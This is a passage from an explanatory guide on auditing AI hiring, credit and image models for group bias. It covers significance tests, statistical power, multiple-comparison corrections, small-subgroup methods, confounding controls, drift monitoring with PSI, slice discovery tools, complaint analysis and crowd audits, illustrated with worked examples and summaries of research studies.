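So chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2.5 points in either direction. The z-score is the observed gap divided by the standard error, 0.10/0.025 = 4.0. By convention, analysts call a gap significant at the 5 per cent level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone produces a value outside that range only 5 per cent of the time. Chance would produce a z-score as extreme as 4.0 about once in 16,000 tries.

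That makes chance a very poor explanation for the gap, but it doesn't mean the gap is large. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, z would be 12.6, although no applicant would be more or less likely to be selected. The z-score also doesn't identify the cause of the gap or give the probability that the tool is fair. The gap among these 2,000 people exists whatever the test shows. The test helps teams decide whether the gap has a systematic cause, and so whether to expect the same among the next 2,000 applicants.

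A confidence interval shows both the size of the gap and the uncertainty about it. The standard error is 0.024 when calculated from each group's own rate instead of the combined one, which gives a 95 per cent interval for the gap of about 5 to 15 percentage points. The corresponding interval for the impact ratio is 0.65 to 0.87. The data are therefore convincing evidence of a gap, but not of an underlying ratio below 0.8. An employer that has promised to suspend the tool below 0.8 should decide beforehand whether the measured ratio or the whole interval must be below that threshold.

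### Does the tool make more mistakes about one group?

Selection rates don't show whether the tool picked the right people. If the team has ground truth, it can also count errors. In hiring, a false positive is an unqualified applicant the tool shortlists. A false negative is a qualified applicant it rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants it rejects.

Suppose that in a trial, trained interviewers assess all 2,000 applicants without seeing the tool's scores. The table gives two possible findings for group B, both consistent with the same 150 people on the shortlist.

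| | Group A | Group B, if 200 are qualified | Group B, if 125 are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,500 | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 600 | 200 | 125 |
| of whom shortlisted | 480 | 120 | 100 |
| Unqualified | 900 | 300 | 375 |
| of whom shortlisted | 120 | 30 | 50 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 13% | 10% | 13% |

If 200 members of group B are qualified, the two groups are equally well qualified, and the tool misses qualified applicants from group B twice as often as those from group A (z = 5.7). If only 125 are qualified, the tool makes errors at the same rate in both groups, and the gap in selection rates reflects a difference in the applicants' qualifications, at least as judged by the interviewers. The employer might then review where it advertises or whether the interviewers' standard is fair. A shortlisted member of group B is still less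 likely to be qualified than one from group A (67 against 80 per cent), which is an example of the conflict between fairness measures.

Error rates need more data than selection rates because each error rate uses only part of a group. In the middle column, group B's false negative rate uses only 200 of its 500 people. Ferrara and colleagues also got wider intervals when they compared only people with a favourable true outcome. The false positive rates in the middle column, 13 and 10 per cent, give a z-score of 1.5, so chance could explain the difference.

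Staff also need to agree on what "positive" means before they compare results. In hiring, it usually means that the model selects the applicant, so a false negative can deny a job to someone who was qualified. In a model that flags welfare claims for investigation, a positive means that the claim looks suspicious, so false positives harm people whose claims are legitimate.

### The same gap among 40 people

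Suppose that 40 members of group B are over 50, and the tool shortlists 12 of them. Their selection rate is 30 per cent, the same as for group B as a whole, and the impact ratio against group A is still 0.75. But the standard error is now 0.078, mostly because the subgroup is so small, and the z-score is about 1.3. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

The gap is as big as before, and the applicants over 50 are no better off than the rest of group B, but there is too little evidence to rule out chance. The 95 per cent interval runs from a 4-point advantage for the subgroup to a 24-point disadvantage. A manager who reads "not significant" as "no problem" has misunderstood the result, and this is probably the most important thing for a course to teach about these tests.

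Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. The test detects a difference if the measured value is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured values scatter around the true difference, and 80 per cent of them fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. So for 80 per cent power, a comparison needs enough people to make the true difference equal to 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

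With n people in each group and rates of 40 and 30 per cent, the variance of the difference is (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7)/n = 0.45/n. Setting 0.10 equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × 0.45/0.10² ≈ 353.

A team therefore needs roughly 350 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this 10-point gap. Halving the gap to 5 points roughly quadruples the number, to about 1,470, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. A subgroup can be somewhat smaller if the comparison group is large, so about 200 people would be enough for a comparison with the 1,500 in group A. With a subgroup of 40, the chance of detecting a real 10-point gap is only about 23 per cent, and the gap would have to be about 20 points for that chance to reach 80 per cent.

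The sample size needed limits how often a team can usefully test. For the earlier CV tool, whose selection rate for women fell to 12 per cent while men's stayed at 20, reliably detecting the gap would take about 325 applications from women and 325 from men. An employer that gets 50 applications a month from women would need more than six months to collect that many, and a test on a single month's applications would miss the gap more than half the time. The employer would do better to test all the applications received since the update together than to start a new count each month.

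### Testing 20 subgroups at once

An audit that covers combinations of sex, age and ethnicity soon involves dozens of comparisons. Each test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. If a team runs 20 independent tests on a tool with no gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). A team that repeats the 20 tests every month can expect about 12 false alarms a year.

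The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests must then meet a 0.25 per cent level, which requires a z-score of about 3.0. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent, even when the subgroups overlap, as women and women over 50 do. The main comparison in the example has a z-score of 4.0, so it passes easily.

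But the stricter cutoff makes small subgroups even harder to protect. The chance of detecting a real 10-point gap among the 40 applicants aged over 50 drops from about 23 per cent to 3 per cent.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The analyst converts each z-score into a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, the limit is 0.0025 for the smallest, 0.005 for the second, 0.0075 for the third, and so on. The analyst finds the last p-value on the list that is within its limit, then reports that gap and all those before it on the list.

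Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the team would report four gaps. Bonferroni leaves only one, while Benjamini–Hochberg leaves three, because the fourth p-value is above its limit of 0.01. For an audit meant to decide where to look next, Benjamini–Hochberg seems the better choice, since a false alarm takes some staff time and a missed gap may go on harming people. If the result will lead straight to a public accusation or a costly withdrawal, Bonferroni is easier to defend.

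A team can also use the first round of tests only to choose which subgroups to test again, then test those few on new applicants. Whichever method it chooses, it has to record how many comparisons it ran. If someone tests 20 subgroups and reports only the worst result, nobody else can correct for the number of comparisons.

### How small is too small?

The z-score becomes unreliable in very small groups. In one test, Ferrara and colleagues used census records to train a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. One subgroup had just two people, girls under 18 whose race the census recorded as "other". The standard formula put the 95 per cent interval for their gap at −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is too narrow for a group of two.

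This happens because the formula estimates variance from the subgroup's own rate. If everyone in the subgroup gets the same prediction, the rate is 0 or 1, the estimated variance is zero, and the interval leaves out nearly all the uncertainty. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that draws repeated samples from the same data, gave the same much too narrow interval because it could only redraw the same two people.

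Ferrara and colleagues therefore choose a method based on sample size. They sort people into four cells, depending on whether they belong to the subgroup and whether they received the favourable outcome. If every cell has at least 30 people, they use a test much like the z-score above. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which first adds one imaginary person to each cell so that no rate is exactly 0 or 1. It then draws thousands of sets of underlying rates that are plausible given the counts, and calculates the gap for each. The middle 95 per cent of these gaps form the interval, and the method reports a violation only if that interval excludes zero. For the two girls, the interval ran from −19 to +49 points, which reflects the uncertainty in such a small group much better.

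Only 12 of the 40 applicants over 50 were shortlisted, so the team would also use the Bayesian test for this group. It would again show no clear evidence of a gap.

The cutoff of 30 is a rule of thumb, but the results did not depend on it much. When Ferrara and colleagues varied the cutoff on the census data, the total number of violations fell from 1,159 with a cutoff of 1 to 1,098 with a cutoff of 10, and hardly changed after that. The imaginary people matter more because they noticeably affect the intervals for the smallest groups, and an analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

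Some subgroups are too small for any result to count as evidence. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if a model rejects 90 per cent of everybody, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can show that they are at a disadvantage. By a rough calculation, a model that ignored group would reject all 35 with a probability of 0.9^35, or about 2.5 per cent, which is the threshold for showing disadvantage in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. With 20 people the probability is 12 per cent, so even rejecting all of them would be weak evidence of disadvantage. The screening tool rejects 62.5 per cent of applicants, for which the same rough calculation gives a minimum of about eight people. Highly selective tools are therefore harder to audit for small groups.

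The size-adaptive tests gave more consistent results than a fixed threshold of 10 points. In some small groups, the threshold indicated a violation in roughly half of 20 random splits of the data, while the tests consistently found too little evidence. In some large groups, the tests detected gaps that the threshold missed. But nobody knows the true gaps in those data, so the more consistent results could still be wrong.

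*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026), which builds on this method, describes an experiment in which researchers generated artificial people and set the gap between groups at 0.15. The model correctly accepted 85 per cent of the qualified people in a large reference group, but only 70 per cent in the disadvantaged subgroups. The researchers varied the size of the subgroups and counted how often a test found the gap statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

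| Qualified people in the subgroup | Runs in which the test certified the gap |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 9% |
| 30 | about 52% |
| 120 | about 95% |

The sizes count only qualified people, so if 40 per cent of applicants are qualified, a size of 120 means a subgroup of 300 applicants. With five qualified people, the test certified a gap in only 9 per cent of the subgroups that had one. In a related part of the experiment, it also certified a gap in about 7 per cent of subgroups that had none, so a certified gap in such a small subgroup is weak evidence of a real one.

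The power formula above predicts about the same result for 120 people, so the experiment mainly confirms the theory. The experiment covers only one size of gap in tidy artificial data, with a very large reference group. A team should redo the calculation for its own case instead of using 120 as a general minimum.

The paper also proposes a score called significant excess, the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. For group B as a whole, the interval is 5 to 15 points, so the excess is about 5 points. For the 40 applicants over 50, the interval includes zero, so the excess is zero. The score combines size and certainty in one number, but a manager could easily mistake a zero for evidence that the model treats the groups equally. In a public data set of 1,000 German loan applicants, divided into about 31 overlapping subgroups, the audit certified an average of 0.3 violations.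 The subgroups averaged about 11 creditworthy people each, so the audit would have missed all but very large gaps.

For this reason, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a subgroup without a certified gap as unresolved. An audit should report the raw gap, the interval, the number of people, and the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected. For the applicants over 50, it would report a gap of 10 points, an interval from −4 to 24 points, a sample of 40 people, and a smallest detectable gap of about 20 points. Readers can then see that the audit has not cleared the tool.

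The team can then collect more data or combine the subgroup with similar ones, although combining groups can hide a problem that affects only one of them. The employer can also adopt a protective policy that doesn't depend on statistical significance, such as having a person read every rejected application from the subgroup.

If the team suspects harm, the paper advises examining the decision process: which features the model uses, how the protected attribute could affect them, and what the organisation's documents show about its practice. For example, if the vendor's documentation reveals that the tool deducts points for qualifications more than 20 years old, the team immediately has better evidence about applicants over 50 than another few months of counting would provide.

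### Does the gap have an innocent cause?

A gap that chance can't explain may still have a lawful or harmless cause. Suppose the employer is filling warehouse and office jobs, and has more vacancies per applicant in the warehouse. The upper half of the table below breaks down the original figures by job. For each job, the tool shortlists the same share of applicants from both groups, and group B's overall rate is lower only because most of its members applied for office jobs.

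| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | | |
| Warehouse | 450 of 900 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Office | 150 of 600 (25%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| All jobs | 600 of 1,500 (40%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| **Another employer** | | |
| Warehouse | 330 of 600 (55%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Office | 270 of 900 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All jobs | 600 of 1,500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

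The lower half shows the reverse. The overall rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1, but in each job the tool's shortlisting rate is 10 percentage points lower for group B. The overall rates hide this difference because most of group B applied for warehouse jobs, where it is easier to get on the shortlist.

Comparing applicants for the same job in this way is called controlling for a feature, in this case the job. To summarise the result, an analyst can calculate how many members of group B the tool would have shortlisted if it had applied group A's rate for each job. For the original employer, that is 50 warehouse applicants and 100 office applicants. The total of 150 matches the number the tool shortlisted, so the shortfall of 50 disappears. For the other employer, the total is 250 (220 plus 30), but the tool shortlisted only 200. With many features, analysts use a regression, a statistical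 model that estimates how much difference group membership still makes when the other recorded features are the same.

Controlling for the wrong feature can hide discrimination. Take the original totals again, but suppose that everyone applied for the same job and the tool deducts points for career breaks. Each group includes 300 people who have had a break, which is a much larger share of group B than of group A. The tool shortlists 20 per cent of people with a break and 45 per cent of people without one, whichever group they belong to. That again gives 600 from group A and 150 from group B, and the gap again disappears when the analyst compares people with the same history. This time, though, the deduction for breaks produced the gap, so controlling for breaks hides the effect that the audit was meant to find.

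The job and the career break affect the arithmetic in the same way, so no calculation on these figures can show that one is a fair explanation and the other is not. Somebody has to judge whether the feature is a good reason to treat applicants differently. In American employment law, the traditional question is whether a selection method with an adverse impact is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Ogletree Deakins notes that the Uniform Guidelines set out how employers can demonstrate this. A driver obviously needs a driving licence, but an employer that deducts points for career breaks should be able to show that people who took one do the job worse.

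Some controls are bad choices because they can hide the unfairness a team is trying to measure. If the tool shortlists everyone with a score above 70, comparing people with the same score will never reveal a gap, even if the scores are unfair. Past performance ratings are nearly as risky, because the managers who gave them may have been biased. Choice of job may also be a poor control if recruiters steered members of group B towards office work.

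An analyst can start by checking for mistakes, such as duplicate records or CVs that the tool misread, and whether the gap appeared with a particular update. The next step is to list the possible controls and ask whether group membership could have influenced each one and whether the job requires it. The analyst should then calculate the gap without controls, and again after adding each one. If the gap shrinks sharply after controlling for career breaks, it probably arises through them, and the employer has to justify using them. Paired tests, which change only one feature of an application, can confirm that the tool responds to that feature.

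Ferrara's thesis includes two methods for models that are harder to inspect. One uses only the applicants' features, their groups and the model's ranking. It removes whatever the legitimate features can explain from both the ranking and the group labels, then tests whether the two are still associated. If they are, members of one group rank lower than similar people in the other. The method can therefore detect bias that an average hides, but someone still has to decide which features are legitimate.

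The other method needs a breakdown of each score into the points that each feature added or took away. A second model then predicts applicants' groups from those points alone. If it does better than chance, features are affecting the groups differently, even if the selection rates are equal. This method would probably detect the deduction for career breaks, but it could also flag a lawful licence requirement if fewer members of one group hold a licence.

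Every control also divides the data into smaller samples. The original employer had only 100 warehouse applicants from group B. Their selection rate matched group A's exactly, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends about 10 percentage points either way, so there could still be a real gap as large as the one that started the investigation.

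## How do teams find problems they did not think to test for?

Comparing selection rates only reveals gaps between groups that somebody chose to compare. Staff at the employer would compare one-column CVs with two-column CVs only if they already suspected that the tool misreads one of them. To find problems like this, teams can watch for changes in a model's inputs and scores, use software to group its mistakes, collect reports from the people who deal with it, or ask outsiders to look for faults.

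### Watching for drift

Banks cannot check a credit model's predictions until borrowers have had time to default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5 per cent. The bank should see about five defaults over the next 12 months, but it has to wait the full year to find out. Meanwhile, it can check whether its current applicants still resemble the people whose records it used to build the model. If they don't, the predictions may be less reliable.

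The standard measure for this is the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst sorts people into bands, by their score or by a feature such as income, and compares each band's share now with its share when the bank built the model. If q is a band's old share and p is its new share, then

PSI = the sum over all bands of (p − q) × ln(p/q),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds a positive amount whether its share rises or falls, because (p − q) and ln(p/q) always have the same sign.

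Suppose 50 per cent of applicants used to score low, 30 per cent medium and 20 per cent high, and the shares are now 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The low band adds −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022 to the population stability index (PSI), the medium band adds nothing, and the high band adds 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041, so the PSI is about 0.06. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) gives the customary rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. An alert set at 0.1 would not go off, even though the share of high scorers has risen by half.

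These cut-offs are the same however many people are in the data. If nothing has changed and the reference data are plentiful, the PSI will average roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of current applicants. With ten bands and 100 applicants a month, that is 0.09, and chance alone will push the index above 0.1 in about one month in three. With 200 applicants, this will happen in about one month in 50. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports that the PSI also gave frequent false alarms in simulated 30-day monitoring cycles when batches had fewer than about 200 cases. Engineers who get too many false alarms start to ignore the alerts or switch them off. Correcting for the number of tests removed many false alarms in the simulations, but it often meant that real drift was missed.

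A single small band can also dominate the index. If a band's share grows from 1 to 8 per cent, this adds 0.07 × ln 8 = 0.15 to the index, enough to trigger an alert. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns of this problem and gives a standard error for the PSI, so that teams can run a significance test instead of relying on fixed cut-offs. But samples in banking are often so large that even a trivial change is statistically significant.

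The PSI would have been almost useless for the CV tool. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply, and the analyst uses two bands, shortlisted and rejected.

| | Shortlisted before the update | Shortlisted after it | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 12% | 0.05 |
| Men | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Everyone | 20% | 16% | 0.01 |

Using more bands could raise these figures, but a monthly report on all applicants would probably still show no cause for alarm. Even the PSI for women alone is below 0.1, although their impact ratio has fallen to 0.6. If men's selection rate had risen by as much as women's fell, the overall PSI would be exactly zero. A team that cares about differences between groups should therefore also track each group's selection rate directly.

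Teams that do receive outcomes can track a model's accuracy instead, but this can also miss a failure in a small subgroup. For *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) trained a simple model on artificial loan applications, then gradually changed the correct answers for one randomly chosen subgroup. They ran four common drift detectors, which look for a rise in the model's errors across all cases. All four were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10 per cent of the data or more, but none did well with much smaller ones. In one illustration, the model's accuracy on a subgroup of 2 per cent fell to zero, while its overall accuracy fell by only about 2 per cent. Each run contained 200,000 cases after training, about 4,000 of them in a subgroup of that size, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the detectors'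 poor results.

The obvious remedy is to check subgroups separately. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, DriftInspector, that does this for many subgroups at once. It first lists every combination of recorded features that covers at least a chosen share of the training data, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector. For each subgroup, it compares the model's current accuracy with its accuracy in a reference period and divides the difference by its standard error, much like a z-score. The method raises an alarm if any subgroup's result exceeds a cut-off, which has to be strict because, with so many subgroups, one could easily exceed a looser cut-off by chance.

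Measuring accuracy requires ground truth, which employers rarely have. But DriftInspector's arithmetic works for any yes-or-no event, so an employer could use it to track the share of each subgroup that the hiring tool shortlists. It would still miss subgroups below the minimum size and groups that the recorded features don't describe.

An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender runs credit checks on the whole population for marketing. Everybody now has an extra enquiry, so a model that counts enquiries rates them as riskier, although nothing else about them has changed. The PSI can't distinguish this from a real change in who is applying. It can also stay low while the model gets worse, for example if inflation makes it harder for the same kinds of borrower to repay.

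Drift monitors detect changes, so they will not find a fault that has been there from the start, for example if the CV tool has always misread two-column CVs.

### Grouping the model's mistakes

Teams can use slice discovery software to find sets of similar cases, called slices, on which a model may do worse than average, without anyone naming the sets first. The team starts with cases for which it knows the right answer and which were not in the model's training data. The software turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar numbers, and then looks for clusters that contain many mistakes. A person looks at examples from each cluster and guesses what they have in common. The team should then collect new cases that fit the guess and check whether the model does worse on them.

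Developers of these tools have often skipped that last step. They judged a slice by its coherence, meaning whether most of its cases fit a single description. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people's guesses were right. The researchers trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. Two slice discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 slices of photographs in which the model often missed the object. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more sets by picking missed photographs at random.

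Fifteen computer science students with some machine learning experience each looked at 12 of these sets, without knowing how the researchers had made them. For each set, they saw 20 photographs and described a group on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers searched for other photographs that matched each description and found enough to check 136 of the 180 guesses. They counted a guess as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that kind of object in general.

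| | Correct guesses | Photographs in the set that fit the guess (average, out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped people guess correctly, but PlaneSpot's advantage over random mistakes was small enough to be due to chance. PlaneSpot's slices were as coherent as Domino's but led to far fewer correct guesses. Within the two tools' slices, the number of photographs that fitted a guess was not significantly associated with whether it was right. Even when at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, only 60 per cent of guesses were correct, about the same as for the two tools' slices overall.

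A coherent slice can mislead. Suppose a team tests the CV tool on 1,000 CVs, 200 of them in two columns, and the tool misjudges 10 per cent of CVs whatever their layout. Software that searches for similar mistakes may group the 20 misjudged two-column CVs together, and anyone who looks at this slice is likely to blame the layout. They would need to check the other 180 two-column CVs to learn that the tool misjudges two-column CVs no more often than the rest.

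People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants looked at each slice. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from the two tools, and each gave a different description for 30 per cent. A team should therefore ask several people to write down their guesses separately, then test each guess.

Newer tools address parts of the problem, but there is little evidence that they lead people to more correct conclusions. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) introduces SemSlicer, which gathers all the cases that match a description, so it is suited to checking a guess. *HiBug2* (2025) includes a test in which people compared the new tool with its predecessor. There were only four participants, and although all of them preferred the new tool on every criterion, this does not show that their conclusions were correct. In Johnson and colleagues' study, participants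 found the slices from both tools easier to describe than random mistakes, yet half of their guesses with PlaneSpot were wrong.

Other developers have tried to automate the guessing. *VISLIX* (2025) uses language models to describe what a slice has in common, but acknowledges that the descriptions can be inconsistent or wrong. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives an example in which Domino's automatic explanation attributed a model's errors on photographs of women to "man". CB-SLICE instead builds its explanations from the concepts the model uses to make a prediction, which should make them more faithful.

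All these tools depend on the test data. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that statistical analysis may not reveal a failure that is rare in the data. If only three of the 1,000 CVs come from people who trained abroad, no software will find a reliable pattern in how the model treats them. The team also needs to know which of the model's answers were wrong, and in hiring that means paying people to assess a sample of CVs.

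### Building a pattern from complaints

Someone who trained abroad may notice the problem at once if the tool rejects her for a job she already does elsewhere. But her complaint is only one case, and the rejection may have another explanation, so the complaints team has to find out whether it is part of a pattern.

Patterns in complaints are much easier to find if staff record every case in the same way: the date, the version of the tool, what the person submitted, what the tool did, and what the person expected. Staff can then look for features that several complaints share and write down a claim specific enough to test, such as "since the March update, the tool has given lower scores to people with a career break of more than six months". To test it, they need the records of all applicants, including those who didn't complain, so that they can compare the selection rates of people with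 and without a break. Complaints alone are not enough, because even if 12 out of 30 mention a career break, breaks may be just as common among the people the tool shortlisted. If the selection rates differ, a paired test can show whether the tool responds to the break itself.

People often find it hard to explain what is wrong with an AI model's output. For *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 11 members of the public to look for harmful biases in an AI image generator. All of them struggled to say which part of a picture was harmful and why, even when they sensed something was off. The researchers therefore designed a report form that asks what the person saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the output would look like with the problem fixed. The person can also say whether the problem concerns their own identity or people they know. One industry practitioner who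 reviewed the reports said this information would help the team decide how much weight to give them without collecting more detailed personal data.

Many harms are invisible in a single case. A student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with an image generator's pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with its pictures of "Indian people", which were much better in quality. A rejected job applicant cannot make such a comparison because she sees only her own result.

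This is one reason why a lack of complaints proves little. Suppose 200 women miss a place on a shortlist because of an update. If one in 20 of them suspects the tool, and one in ten of those complains, the employer should expect one complaint on average and has a 37 per cent chance of receiving none. Complaints can also rise for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as a newspaper article or an easier complaint form.

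Frontline staff can find some of the problems that nobody reports, but only if they see the right cases. A recruiter who reads only shortlisted CVs could also read a random sample of rejected ones each month. If the tool has misread 10 per cent of the rejected CVs, a sample of 30 will contain at least one misread CV about 96 per cent of the time. The recruiter still has to recognise the error, for instance by noticing that the score doesn't fit the applicant's work history.

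Teams also have to decide which reports deserve attention, and doing so by majority vote is risky. Deng and colleagues asked 84 crowd workers to check the reports in their main study. On average, about 80 per cent of those who checked a report could understand why its author found the output harmful. But a few reports made sense to every member of the research team and not to most of the crowd workers. The researchers suspected that these came from people whose groups were poorly represented among the checkers. An organisation that discards every report most reviewers find puzzling may therefore miss the problems its own staff would not have thought of.

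### Asking outsiders to look

An organisation can invite people to search for problems instead of waiting for complaints. In Deng and colleagues' main study, 45 students at an American university used the WeAudit system to examine Stable Diffusion, an image generator. After a ten-minute introduction, they worked alone for 40 minutes. The system let them compare the results of two prompts side by side, review their earlier attempts, read examples from expert audits and see which topics others had covered. They could then discuss the reports in an online forum for three weeks.

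The students wrote 164 reports, 74 per cent of which compared the results of different prompts. They tried about five sets of prompts for each report they submitted. Those who read more of the expert examples submitted more reports per prompt they tried, but these reports were often close variations on the examples. If the aim is to find something new, an organiser could let people explore for a while before showing them any examples.

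The coverage was also uneven. Race and gender made up more than two-thirds of the tags that students used to describe the affected groups, and nobody tagged a report with both education and disability. This gap reflects what the students looked for, so it can't be used to judge how the generator treats disabled people with different levels of education. Some students explored neglected topics after seeing which ones others had missed, but a large imbalance remained.

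Ten professionals who evaluate generative AI reviewed the results and found the reports useful. However, they were imagining how they might use the reports, and the study did not track whether any report led to a correction. Several said they would prioritize problems that surprised other users, partly because these might attract press attention. Deng and colleagues worry that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people harmed.

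Four months later, the researchers contacted the 37 students who had agreed to a follow-up. Seventeen replied, and 15 of them said the session had changed their awareness of how generative AI might cause harm or perpetuate bias. About half of the 17 said they had since looked for such problems in everyday life. This is a good sign, but the 15 are only a third of the original group, and students who got something out of the session were probably more likely to reply. The researchers also had no comparison group and did not test whether the students had become better at finding problems.

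Outsiders can also help rank problems that software has already found. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, by Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), concerns AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking travel. The researchers started with a US government survey of how Americans spend their time, to avoid looking only at obvious topics such as hiring. For each activity, a language model wrote a scenario with two reasonable choices. The researchers then told the agents to play people of different races, gender identities or political views, using 20 invented characters for each group, and compared the agents' choices.

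The researchers kept 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In one, only 25 per cent of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. When the researchers ran 306 of the scenarios on two other companies' models, the groups came out in the same order more than 90 per cent of the time, so most of the differences are probably not due to chance or specific to one model. But the atlas can't show how common such biases are, because when a scenario produced no significant difference, the software could write a new one for the same activity up to three times. The agents were also told which group they represented, whereas a real shopping agent might have to infer it.

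Next, 500 American adults made 8,010 choices between pairs of these scenarios, each time picking the one that more urgently needed a review for bias. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. But when the researchers combined the choices, 36 scenarios ranked clearly above average and 34 clearly below, a total of 70, compared with about 17 when they shuffled the choices at random. A large crowd can therefore produce a rough ranking even when any two members agree little more often than chance.

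The ranking is less clearly a measure of harm. Participants gave priority to scenarios with higher stakes and to those in which every character in a group made the same choice. The size of the difference between groups mattered only for political views. Scenarios about gender identity ranked lowest, even some with extreme differences. In one of these, all the non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones, and some participants found this believable.

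The participants' explanations show why that is a problem. In another scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women seem fearful, while another thought it was realistic. Some flagged a result because it contradicted a stereotype. When male characters called a child's carer more often than female ones did, one participant thought the numbers looked wrong because they believed women are more attentive to children. Comments like these were a small minority of the written comments, but an organisation can't rely on a crowd to flag a stereotype that much of the crowd believes. Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping dissenting opinions alongside the ranking and recruiting people from the groups that the scenarios portray.

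### What do teams do in practice?

Few organisations seem to use all four approaches. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning, most of whom lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States. Seventy-seven per cent said they monitored their deployed systems. Of all participants, 47 per cent reported using automated methods, 19 per cent manual checks, 9 per cent user feedback and 2 per cent a combination of these.

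Most of this monitoring concerned accuracy, speed and computing resources. Participants said fairness was important to them, but few reported monitoring it. Those who described their difficulties mentioned the time it takes to choose measures, set alert thresholds and deal with false alarms. One said it was hard to check fairness across subgroups because some had too little ground-truth data. The researchers recruited participants through social media and a paid survey site, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the industry.

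Finding and fixing a problem usually took one to two days for 44 per cent of participants, and three days to more than a week for about 40 per cent. These figures probably make monitoring look faster than it is, because people can report times only for problems they found. A fall in one subgroup's selection rate, which is harder to notice than a slow server, could go undetected for years.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a wider review of 94 sources, found a similar imbalance. The sources, which included academic papers, practitioner studies and monitoring vendors' websites, described many automated ways to detect a problem and send an alert, but offered much less support for working out what caused it. Methods that look for problems in subgroups received little attention, as did feedback from people. Of the 78 sources that presented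 a tool or method, 45 offered no formal evaluation of it, and only nine had evaluated it in live use. Buyers should therefore ask vendors for evidence that their tools have found real problems.

The most commonly mentioned difficulty, raised by 31 sources, was tracing a problem to its cause when a system has many connected parts. For the CV tool, the team can run the same CVs through both versions to see how much of the fall in women's selection rate, from 20 to 12 per cent, is due to the update. Suppose the old version would have shortlisted 19 per cent of the women whose CVs arrived after the update. Then the change in applicants explains about one percentage point of the fall, and the new version about seven. The team would still have to find out which part of the new version was responsible. None of the 94 sources described monitoring that covered every layer of a system, from the incoming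 data to the decisions people make with the results.

Gaps in skills and organisation were a close second, raised by 30 sources. These counts measure how often authors raised a difficulty, not how many organisations have it, but they fit what practitioners told NIST about unclear responsibilities and a shortage of expertise. Simpler dashboards and better documentation can help less technical staff use a monitor. According to the review, the problem of deciding which team owns each monitor and who must act on its alerts is still largely unsolved.

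## How are language models checked for hidden biases and odd habits?

Comparing the old and new versions of a tool on the same CVs works well for a scoring model, but a language model may recommend an interview on one run and reject the same CV on the next. For *Thought Branches* (2025), researchers ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, 100 times on each of a set of job applications. They found eight applications on which the answers varied widely, with an average of 46 per cent in favour. They chose this model because its answers varied, so other models may be more consistent.

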